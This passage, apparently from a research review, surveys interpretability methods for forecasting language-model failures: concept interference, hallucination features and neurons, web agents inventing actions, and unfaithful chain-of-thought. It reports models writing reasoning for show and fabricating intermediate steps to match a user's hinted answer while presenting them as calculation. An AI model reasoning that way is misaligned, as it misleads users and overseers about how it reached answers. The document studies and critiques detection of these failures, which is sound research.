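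Sun split addition into 64 types according to the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for a long number plus a short one differed from those for a short number plus a long one. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition should use the same circuit for both. Sun therefore expected a difference in accuracy and found one. For example, the model was right 70 per cent of the time when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47 per cent when the two-digit number came first.

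His other test used Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions such as "not (True)". Brackets make no difference when "not" is the only operator, but the model used a different circuit when they were present, and its performance dropped by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the meaning. Sun regards different circuits as a good sign for these expressions, and the model's performance on them was indeed more stable.

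The same measurement can therefore count for or against a model, and researchers must decide which before they see its accuracy. Sun gives reasons for each expectation but no record that he set it in advance. Measuring the circuits also requires running the model on each type of problem with known answers, and researchers could then count its mistakes directly, which makes the method more useful for explaining why accuracy varies than for finding out where it will be low. Makou and colleagues found that different circuits in the Pythia models can implement the same mechanism, so a difference between circuits doesn't necessarily imply a failure.

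### Angles between concepts

None of the methods so far could rank a large number of untested questions by risk without running the model on them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attempt this for questions that combine two or more concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent some of them must lie close together. This need not cause errors in a noiseless model, but noise makes close directions hard to tell apart. The researchers hypothesize that a model will struggle to combine concepts whose directions are close.

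For *n* concepts with directions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, they define interference as

*I* = the largest value, over all concepts *i*, of (1/*n*) × the sum of |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)| over the other concepts *j*.

Suppose that in the command "jump left twice" the cosine is 0.6 between "jump" and "left", 0.2 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.1 between "left" and "twice". The sums are 0.8 for "jump", 0.7 for "left" and 0.3 for "twice", so the interference is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. With only two concepts, the interference is half their cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 0.25 for directions 60 degrees apart.

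To assess "the birth year of the author of *1984*", the researchers run the model separately on "the author of *1984*" and "the birth year of George Orwell". They measure the angle between the activations at the end of these two questions and rank the combined question by that angle, without running the model on the combined question. They keep only cases in which the model answers both parts correctly, so any error should come from combining them.

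For individual questions of this kind, the correlation between interference and a correct answer is −0.210, so the interference score accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Reports of this work cite a correlation of −0.855, which the paper gives for groups of questions with similar scores. Averaging within groups removes most of the noise. (An appendix gives 0.885 for what seems to be the same comparison, ordered in the opposite direction.)

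Llama-3.2-3B, the model in this test, got 78.4 per cent of the combined questions wrong. Lu and colleagues measured the ranking by PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged questions that are failures, averaged as the flagged list grows. A random ranking would score 0.784, and theirs scored 0.873. This is a real improvement, but the model fails so many of these questions that even a random ranking scores high.

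The result also depends on an adjustment. Activations cluster by topic and type of prompt, and the researchers subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation for individual questions changes sign to +0.178, and the ranking does slightly worse than chance. Lu and colleagues justify the adjustment by showing that, even without it, higher interference goes with more errors within each pair of clusters. Still, they identified the clusters by looking at plots of the data, so the adjustment could be criticised as a post hoc fit. The strongest evidence against this is that two other models gave similar results with automatic clustering. PR-AUC was 0.836 against a base rate of 0.786 for OLMo-7B, and 0.699 against 0.603 for Qwen2.5-14B. For both models, however, accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the riskiest tenth of the ranking, which a developer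 would test first.

The researchers also tested facts in ten languages, scoring each one by the angle between the English fact and directions typical of the other language. The score beat the base rate for every language in Llama-3.2-3B, and for 19 of 20 combinations of language and model across two others. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may recall some facts in Chinese directly. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested.

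A forecast for a whole topic, such as national capitals in Japanese, would come closer to identifying a new class of failures, but the evidence at this level is weaker. For two-step questions, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.61 in Llama-3.2-3B but not statistically significant in the other two models. For facts in other languages, the correlation was significant in five of the ten languages and slightly positive in Vietnamese.

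One experiment with toy models tested whether the angles reveal anything beyond the training data. The researchers trained models on the same simple commands with different random seeds and kept 75. For each model, they compared its own ranking of risky commands with the 74 rankings from the others. If the angles reflected only the shared data, a model's own ranking should come 38th from the bottom on average. It came 42nd, a slight advantage that is unlikely to be chance. Most of what the angles predict seems to be common to all models trained on the same data. The evidence that interference causes the errors is also correlational. If it does cause them, pushing two concept directions apart should reduce the errors.

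### Beyond toy tasks

The methods that reach furthest into ordinary language use are not the ones with the best scores.

| Study | Largest model in the tests of failure | Needs the model to run on the test input | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 19 million parameters | no | which rule a model will follow |
| Sun | 2 billion | yes | which versions of a task differ in accuracy |
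| Huang and colleagues | 13 billion | yes | whether an answer is wrong |
| Tony Wang and colleagues | 13 billion | no | a prompt that will mislead the model |
| Lu and colleagues | 14 billion | no | which combinations are riskier |

Huang and colleagues had their greatest success on the indirect-object task, for which researchers already had a detailed algorithm. For the multiple-choice questions, covering 57 subjects, researchers knew how the model selects an option but not how it works out answers in subjects such as law or algebra. The advantage over predictions based on the model's own confidence fell to 0.04 on these questions. The AIMO challenge poses a similar problem for competition mathematics, where the relevant mechanism is even less clear.

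Adversarial Concept Search doesn't require knowing the model's algorithm, so it can cover thousands of factual questions. But it only modestly shifts the estimated odds of failure on each one. It also applies only to questions that divide into known parts, and the researchers chose which layer to read by testing the model on a tenth of the combined questions. It is still the best example here of a systematic forecast on pretrained language models, because the remaining questions could be ranked before the model had answered any of them. The California prompt was a bolder prediction, but it is a single case, and the success rate of such predictions is unknown.

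## Predicting hallucinations from features for known and unknown names

Adversarial Concept Search ranks only questions whose parts a model can answer separately. It leaves out questions about facts the model never learned, and models often invent answers to these. Researchers have a fairly detailed explanation of this failure, and it implies which names are most likely to trigger it.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

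In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that are active in every chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline questions by default. A name also activates "unknown name" features, which add to this tendency. When the name is familiar, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing a question about Jordan's sport with the same question about the obscure Michael Batkin, and then applied this explanation to Karpathy.

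A familiar name can therefore suppress the refusal, as Karpathy's did, even when the model lacks the particular fact. With the refusal suppressed, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible answer.

Ferrando and colleagues reached a similar account of Gemma 2 by a different route. They asked it about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. Each feature of their sparse autoencoders then received a score:

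*s* = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active).

They calculated this separately for the four types of entity and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across them, so a feature that recognised only films would not qualify. Reversing the subtraction gave the best feature for unknown entities. They also found that the attention heads that retrieve facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced this attention, so the feature may interfere with recall as well as encouraging the model to decline.

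Other interventions support the link between these features and refusals. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on a question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly.

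However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Both teams also needed strong interventions, and Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activations. The features can change whether a model declines, but their effect at natural strength is less clear.

Very little of this was predicted in advance. Ferrando and colleagues expected songs released after the models' training data ended to activate the "unknown" features more and the "known" features less, and they found this pattern when they checked 283 such titles. The prediction didn't cover what the models would say about the songs.

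They also looked for features whose activation just before an answer differs between right and wrong answers. The best one, which also activates on text about undisclosed facts, separated right from wrong answers to held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.73. This test measures run-time detection on new inputs of the same kind. The feature is not part of the known-entity account, so its success is little evidence for that account.

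### Which names should be the riskiest?

For a model to invent an answer, it must fail to decline and it must lack the fact. The chance of an invention is therefore

P(model answers) × P(fact is missing, given that it answers).

The account implies that the first probability rises with familiarity. The second should fall, because models usually know more about familiar people. The following made-up figures show the result of multiplying the two.

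| Name | Model answers | Fact is missing | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Familiar but poorly documented | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Famous | 98% | 5% | 5% |

Invented answers are most common for moderately famous people if the model comes to recognize a name before it has learned most of the facts about that person. If recognition and knowledge grew together, there might be no peak. A model that rarely declines to answer would also show no peak, because its invented answers would become less common as fame increased.

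Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues tested this implication, but several later studies bear on it. *HalluHard* (2026) compares made-up artworks and research papers with real but niche ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to decline when the item was made up, and they struggled with the niche items, which fits the lower half of the curve. The suggested reason is that niche items leave some trace in the training data. This is close to the known-entity account, but it is a hypothesis about behaviour that isn't based on measuring any feature.

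Results for more famous subjects are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts LLaMA-3-8B's answers by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, based on an association with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, with no such association | 94% | 34% |

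The overall error rate fell from 95 to 48 per cent. Each column adds up to 100 per cent without any refusals, so these figures can't show what a refusal mechanism does. But errors like the Karpathy answer, which drew on a real association with deep learning, rose from about 1 to 29 per cent of all errors.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists. In 61 per cent of the 2,925 questions, the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and the models did no worse on those questions. When at least one of the two was among the most famous 1 per cent, error rates were lower in all eight settings, for example 28 instead of 38 per cent for one version of DeepSeek. Fame alone therefore doesn't produce errors. This fits the account because very famous scientists are also well documented. However, choosing between two names is easier than recalling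 a paper unaided.

The account fits less well for names that a model has never seen, which should make the model decline to answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, wrote 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a star and its constellation or a company and its chief executive. Four models often answered anyway, and one placed the non-existent star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius.

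The researchers' explanation is that some relations have a simple structure inside the model. Suppose *s* is the model's vector for a landmark and *o* its vector for the landmark's country. If a single linear map *ô* = *Ws* + *b* turns most landmarks into roughly the right country, the model can apply it to any name and get a plausible answer. They fitted a map for each relation on real facts, then scored it on other real facts by

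the average of cos(*ô*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*),

which measures how much closer the map brings the subject's vector to the answer's. In their examples, the score is 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

The models invented more answers about made-up subjects for relations with higher scores. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, so the score accounted for a third to 70 per cent of the variation. This is close to a real forecast, because the scores come from real facts and could rank the relations before anyone asked about a made-up name. But the evidence is only a correlation across 15 relations. Relations such as "country" also have few likely answers, which makes guessing easier, and the controls only partly correct for this. The instruction to answer in "a single short phrase" may have discouraged refusals.

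None of these studies measured the known-entity features for a new list of names and used them to predict the model's answers. The best test would hold documentation fixed by using questions that sound answerable but whose answers the model cannot know. Researchers could rank the names by how strongly they activate the "known" features and predict that the model will invent answers more often for higher-ranked names. If it did not, the result would cast serious doubt on the account.

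### Neurons that mark wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from wrong answers in general instead of from names. They asked six models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, a large dataset, and sampled ten answers per question from each model. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without ever declining.

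This choice affects what the neurons can represent. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulations, which persist however the model is run, from errors the model makes even though it knows the fact and can answer correctly on another attempt. Requiring ten wrong answers out of ten mostly selects confabulations, which the known-entity account also describes.

Next, they measured each neuron's contribution at each token:

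contribution = (length of the vector that the neuron alone adds) / (length of the whole MLP layer's output).

They averaged this over the words that state the answer, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is". They then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer words in wrong replies from the answer words in right replies and from all the surrounding words. A penalty set most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the neurons left with positive weights are the "hallucination neurons". These make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

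The classifier then judged single answers to new questions, including biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Its accuracies for three of the models were as follows.

| Model | General knowledge | Biomedical | Made-up things | Made-up things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
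| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

In five of the six models, the chosen neurons detected hallucinations about made-up things better than an equal number of random neurons, which is a success under distribution shift. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, they did worse than random neurons. The method detects hallucinations rather than forecasting them, because it reads the neurons on the words of an answer the model has already given.

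Gao and colleagues proposed that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, even when this reduces accuracy. They therefore predicted that multiplying the neurons' activity would also change behaviour unrelated to trivia. They tried factors from 0 to 3 on questions with false premises, misleading passages, users who dispute a correct answer, and harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests. Some of the curves dipped, perhaps because tripling the activity pushed the models outside their normal range.

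This is better evidence that the neurons affect compliance than that they cause invented facts. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, set such neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found a significant effect in Gemma 3 4B, but it was a drop in accuracy. Zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for random neurons. They scored refusals as wrong, so the model may have refused more often, but the result doesn't show that it invented less.

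### Do the neurons work in other domains?

If hallucination has one mechanism, a classifier trained in one domain should work in others. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of six domains, trained a classifier on each domain, and tested every classifier on all six. The table gives the average AUROC, with the training domain on the left.

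| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

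The detectors' mean score was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, the latter not far above guessing. The gap was at least 0.16 for every model. Detectors transferred reasonably well only between legal and scientific questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination mechanisms, and that developers must train a detector for each domain.

The main objection is that most of these datasets don't measure hallucination. The general questions come from TriviaQA, where a model can invent an answer. The financial task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, and a model that labels a neutral sentence "positive" has made a mistake but hasn't made anything up. The code task is to say whether a program has a security flaw, and the moral task is to judge whether an action is acceptable. The legal and science questions are multiple choice.

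The objection might also explain some of the odder results. In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so it tended to assign higher risk to correct answers than to wrong ones. If some of the chosen neurons mark the answer "yes", they would predict errors in a domain where the model answers "yes" too often and correct answers in one where it does so too rarely. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that the same neurons have opposite roles in the two domains. Some of the test samples were also small, with as few as 26 questions.

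Cavus and colleagues trained classifiers for Gemma 3 4B only on factual questions, which included TriviaQA, biomedical questions and questions people had typed into a search engine. The classifiers had a mean AUROC of 0.83 on the datasets they were trained on and 0.73 on the others, where it ranged from 0.626 to 0.868. This gap is less than half the one Vaddi and Vaddi found. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, but it suggests that part of the failure to transfer came from mixing inventions with other mistakes. Some of the gap remains even with factual questions alone. The biomedical classifier had the highest AUROC on its own questions, 0.969, and the lowest on the others.

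The same experiments suggest that the warning signal is spread over many neurons and that the method picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had not selected. No neuron was selected in all three datasets. The classifier trained on search questions shared no neurons with the one trained on biomedical questions, yet it scored 0.809 on biomedical questions.

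### Predicting bad summaries from the source text

A model can also add false claims to a summary when the correct information is in its prompt. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (badly hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict the scores from sparse-autoencoder features active while Gemma processed the article, using each feature's highest value in the text.

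Features from layer 11 predicted the scores best, accounting for 27 per cent of the variation in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the predictor to nine tenths of the articles and tests it on the rest. When the task was only to predict whether a summary would score above or below the median, the predictor was right 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Features from layer 18 predicted the scores no better than chance.

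This prediction comes earlier than the one from the hallucination neurons because it doesn't use any of the summary. But the model still has to read the article, so this is run-time detection on new inputs of the same kind. A developer could use it to rank articles by hallucination risk before generating any summaries. The prediction might partly reflect the article's length, since a feature's highest value tends to rise with the number of words.

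Suresh and colleagues also set the ten most predictive features, out of 16,384, to zero. For the worst quarter of summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. That is a large change for so few features, but selecting the worst cases exaggerates it. Some of those summaries were probably bad partly by chance, so a second attempt would tend to get a lower, better score even if the features had no effect. Zeroing ten random features on the same articles would show how much of the drop to discount.

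Their broader explanation is that a model imposes familiar concepts on input it can't interpret. When they shuffled the words of ordinary text, a small language model activated up to 81 more features on average. If the explanation is right, shuffled articles should produce less faithful summaries, and finer shuffling should make the summaries less faithful still. The summary experiment used ordinary articles, so it doesn't test this prediction.

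### Web agents that invent buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied inventions in a more practical setting, using an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the page's available actions and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain.

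A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these inventions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. A similar probe was read just as the agent began to name the page element. Steering along that probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of invented actions but made 7 per cent of valid ones invalid. At the agent's original error rate, this would reduce invented actions from 326 to about 96 per thousand, and the steering would have caused roughly half of those 96.

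The probe worked on new tasks in the same format. Aghzal and colleagues also tested a mild distribution shift, presenting the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a format for structured data. The probe became much less accurate, and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction had apparently captured something about the format as well as the failure.

A mechanistic explanation might have held up better after the change, but the researchers could not find one. Their best intervention on selected attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9 per cent of the inventions, and the sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between valid and invented actions had no clear connection with the failure. No simple rule about the input predicted the failure either. When the researchers removed the agent's chosen action from the list, it invented an element in only 38 per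 cent of cases, so the absence of the agent's preferred element is not a reliable predictor, even though many of the invented elements were things that websites commonly have, such as a search box.

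## Predicting where written reasoning will be unfaithful

Unfaithful reasoning is harder to recognise than an invented button, which isn't on the page's list of actions. Every line of a written calculation may look sound even though the model reached its answer another way, so researchers need evidence about what happened inside the model.

### Calculating, guessing and working backwards

Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits for three maths prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt that required the square root of 0.64, the circuit showed the model finding the square root of 64, so the written step matched an internal one. The other two prompts were versions of the cosine problem, and the user suggested an answer in only one of them. The researchers saw no real calculation in the version without a suggestion, but they say their method is incomplete and may have missed something. For example,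 the model might favour values near 1 or −1, which are the most likely cosines of a random number.

In the other version, the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4 by reversing the last step, a multiplication by 5. Features for 4 and for dividing by 5 activated features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which activated features for saying "8". The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

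To test this account, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing any group weakened the groups after it in the circuit. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects. The results are good evidence that the user's suggestion caused the written cosine.

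This account is based only on three prompts, two of them about the same cosine, and variants with other suggested answers. The researchers also had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. They cannot explain why the model used the suggestion, because their method doesn't trace what causes the model's attention patterns. A forecaster would need that explanation to predict which hints a model will follow.

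### What the account implies for new problems

If the account is right, the model should work backwards when it can't do a calculation, the prompt suggests an answer, and the remaining steps are easy to reverse. The account also implies which intermediate number the model will write.

| Problem | Suggested answer | Value the model should write for the cosine or root |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × the cosine of a large number | 3 | 0.6 |
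| 4 × the cosine of a large number | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 × the cosine of a large number | 40 | 8, which is impossible for a cosine |
| 5 × the square root of 0.64 | 3 | 0.8, the true value |

The prediction for a suggested answer of 40 is the most likely to be wrong, because the model may well have a check for whether the result could be a cosine, and the published circuit doesn't include one.

Researchers could first have the model do each calculation without a hint, to find out which ones it can't do. They might then predict that the written value will equal the suggested answer divided by the multiplier in at least 70 per cent of the problems it can't do, and in fewer than 10 per cent of those it can. It would count strongly against the account if the model worked backwards equally often on both kinds of problem. It would also count against the account if the model wrote an unrelated cosine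 and then switched to the user's answer in the last line. Anyone who knows that models tend to follow hints could predict the final answer, so the intermediate value is the more informative part of the prediction. Getting that value right would still not be conclusive, since someone who expects the written steps to be consistent would predict the same value. Suppressing the features for the suggested answer on these new problems would be a stronger test.

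### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Most other attempts to predict unfaithful reasoning use probes instead of circuits. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they trained a probe on 500 questions to predict the model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason, then tested the probe on 500 more. On three of the tasks, including spotting anachronisms, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 model-task pairs.

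These probes predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. Gemma 2 9B got 87.8 per cent of the anachronism questions right, so a perfect answer key would mispredict about an eighth of its answers. The probe's AUROC of 0.999 means that it also predicted nearly all the mistakes.

The probes did worse on the fourth task, logical deduction. Cox and colleagues suggest that models work out these answers while reasoning, since written reasoning improves their accuracy most on this task. The results for individual models don't fit this explanation well.

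| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were the easiest to predict beforehand, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest to predict. Perhaps the weaker models were partly guessing, which would make their answers hard to predict whether or not the reasoning mattered.

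Adding the probe's direction to the activations during reasoning changed the models' answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The first pattern resembles working backwards from a hint, but the second shows that a model can also reach an answer fixed in advance without adjusting its reasoning to support it.

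However, an early answer doesn't make the later reasoning unfaithful, because a model may already have an answer and still give sound reasons for it. The early answer can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronism questions with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested much larger models and tracked the answer over the course of the reasoning. They compared a probe with another language model that read the reasoning so far and tried to identify the answer the first model had settled on. The gap between how fast the two gained accuracy measures how much of the reasoning is for show. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux,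 and further training on 20 questions hardly improved it. But interrupting the model and asking for its answer, which doesn't require a probe, gave a similar contrast, 0.505 against 0.010.

These results suggest that on easy questions the written reasoning mostly doesn't affect the answer, because the model already has one. The circuit account predicts that on hard questions a model will work backwards, and the answer it starts from may be the user's. Both can be true, so a forecast based on difficulty alone would miss one of the two failures.

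Probes are harder to interpret once the reasoning has begun. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes at the point just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the 18.6 per cent expected by chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B, where the final answer was easier to identify, though the task and type of probe were also different. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, probes for the decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as the 0.631 for a predictor that used only text. Their AUROC jumped to 0.976 at the end, but by then the activations may simply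 contain what the model has written.

### Predicting whether a model will follow a hint

The probes in *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) come closer to predicting unfaithful reasoning itself. The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, or a tag marking one option as correct. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and used a keyword filter to remove cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint.

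Before the models had written any reasoning, probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 on new questions. In a narrower test, all the responses agreed with the hint, and the probes had to tell when the model would have given the same answer without the hint. They did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, after it had read the complete reasoning, though a stronger model might do better than GPT-5-nano.

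Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems, and the smallest model followed them more than the other two. Both results are roughly what the circuit account implies if the models could do most of the algebra and the smallest was the least able. But the study didn't compare problems each model could solve with ones it couldn't, so the results support the account only weakly.

The probes can warn a developer before the reasoning starts, but only after the model has processed the hinted question. They were trained and tested on the same kinds of hint, and Mirtaheri and Belkin say they still need testing on other tasks and on less explicit influences.

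### Which reasoning counts as unfaithful?

Researchers can usually score a hallucination by checking the facts, but they have no comparable record of the reasoning a model really used. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call that process unobservable and rely on visible signs instead. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models, looking for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. After they discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that they came to apply the same criteria, but not that the criteria identify what happened inside the model. The experts might well have accepted the cosine calculation, which looked like ordinary working.

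Changing or removing the hint gives a label that doesn't depend on reading the text. If the answer changes with the hint, the hint probably influenced it. But the comparison is unreliable when a model's answers vary between attempts. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that a model got wrong at first and right once the user suggested the correct answer. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59 per cent of these problems. Many of the hint's apparent effects may therefore have been luck. Asking each question many times with and without the hint would help. So would always taking the model's most likely next word, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did.

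A hint may also influence an answer by drawing attention to an option that the model then supports with sound reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Suppose a hint raises the probability of an answer from 0.2 to 0.8. Researchers then place the reasoning the model wrote with the hint after the same question without the hint. If the probability is now 0.7, most of the increase came through the text.

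The cosine problem shows why this measure isn't enough to establish faithfulness. The hint led the model to write 0.8, and multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, so the hint seems to have affected the answer through the written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues still call that reasoning unfaithful because the model presented 0.8 as a cosine when it had obtained the number by division.

Removing steps from the reasoning has a similar problem. Under one common score, reasoning counts as more faithful the more the answer depends on each step. On FaithCoT-Bench, Angdembay and colleagues found that this score tended to be higher for reasoning the experts had labelled unfaithful (AUROC 0.349). They argue that a model that can solve a problem can recover from a missing step, whereas a justification built around a fixed answer may no longer support that answer once a step is removed. *Thought Branches* (2025)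 proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find the sentences through which a hint changes the answer. This could locate the 0.8 but would not reveal that the model got it by division.

To test whether a circuit account predicts unfaithful reasoning, researchers would need to check its predictions against something other than the circuit, such as the written values in the cosine problems. If they call reasoning unfaithful because a circuit shows the model working backwards, the circuit account can't be wrong about those cases.

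### Tests on new kinds of unfaithful reasoning

The choice of label strongly affects how well a detector appears to work. In FaithCoT-Bench, 69 per cent of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found that answer correctness alone predicted the experts' labels with an AUROC of about 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, reading the question and the reasoning, scored 0.782.

The researchers also trained probes on artificial examples of unfaithful reasoning and tested them on the experts' labels. In one set of examples, the models had been told to justify a given answer. Probes could recognise this kind of reasoning in all seven models tested, but Llama-3.1-8B's probe averaged only 0.431 at separating faithful from unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers. A probe trained on the hint examples averaged 0.616 on the same test, modestly better than guessing. A probe that saw only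 the questions averaged 0.413, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the hint probe's score. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the hint probe scored 0.484, no better than guessing. All the probes except the question-only one read the finished reasoning, so they were detecting unfaithfulness under distribution shift.

Lindsey and colleagues asked whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning produce different patterns in a model's circuits that hold across prompts. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for similar patterns in reasoning errors. They traced a graph of active features for each reasoning step in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier on properties such as the number of features and how densely they were connected. It identified wrong steps in arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best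 baseline. When they applied the arithmetic classifier to word problems, it scored 0.570, below the baseline's 0.626. The study also tested for correctness rather than faithfulness, and a wrong step can be a faithful record of a wrong calculation.

The detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces a small circuit for each sentence of a model's reasoning and measures how far the sequence of circuits differs from the model's representation of the written sentences. On logic questions it was 69.0 per cent accurate, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next best method. On F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, it was only slightly ahead of a language-model judge, at 60.8 to 59.4. When it was trained on one subject and tested on another, F1 usually fell by more than half if either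 subject was mathematics. The detector learns from the experts' labels in FaithCoT-Bench, so uncertainty in those labels carries over to its results. It also can't run until the reasoning is complete.

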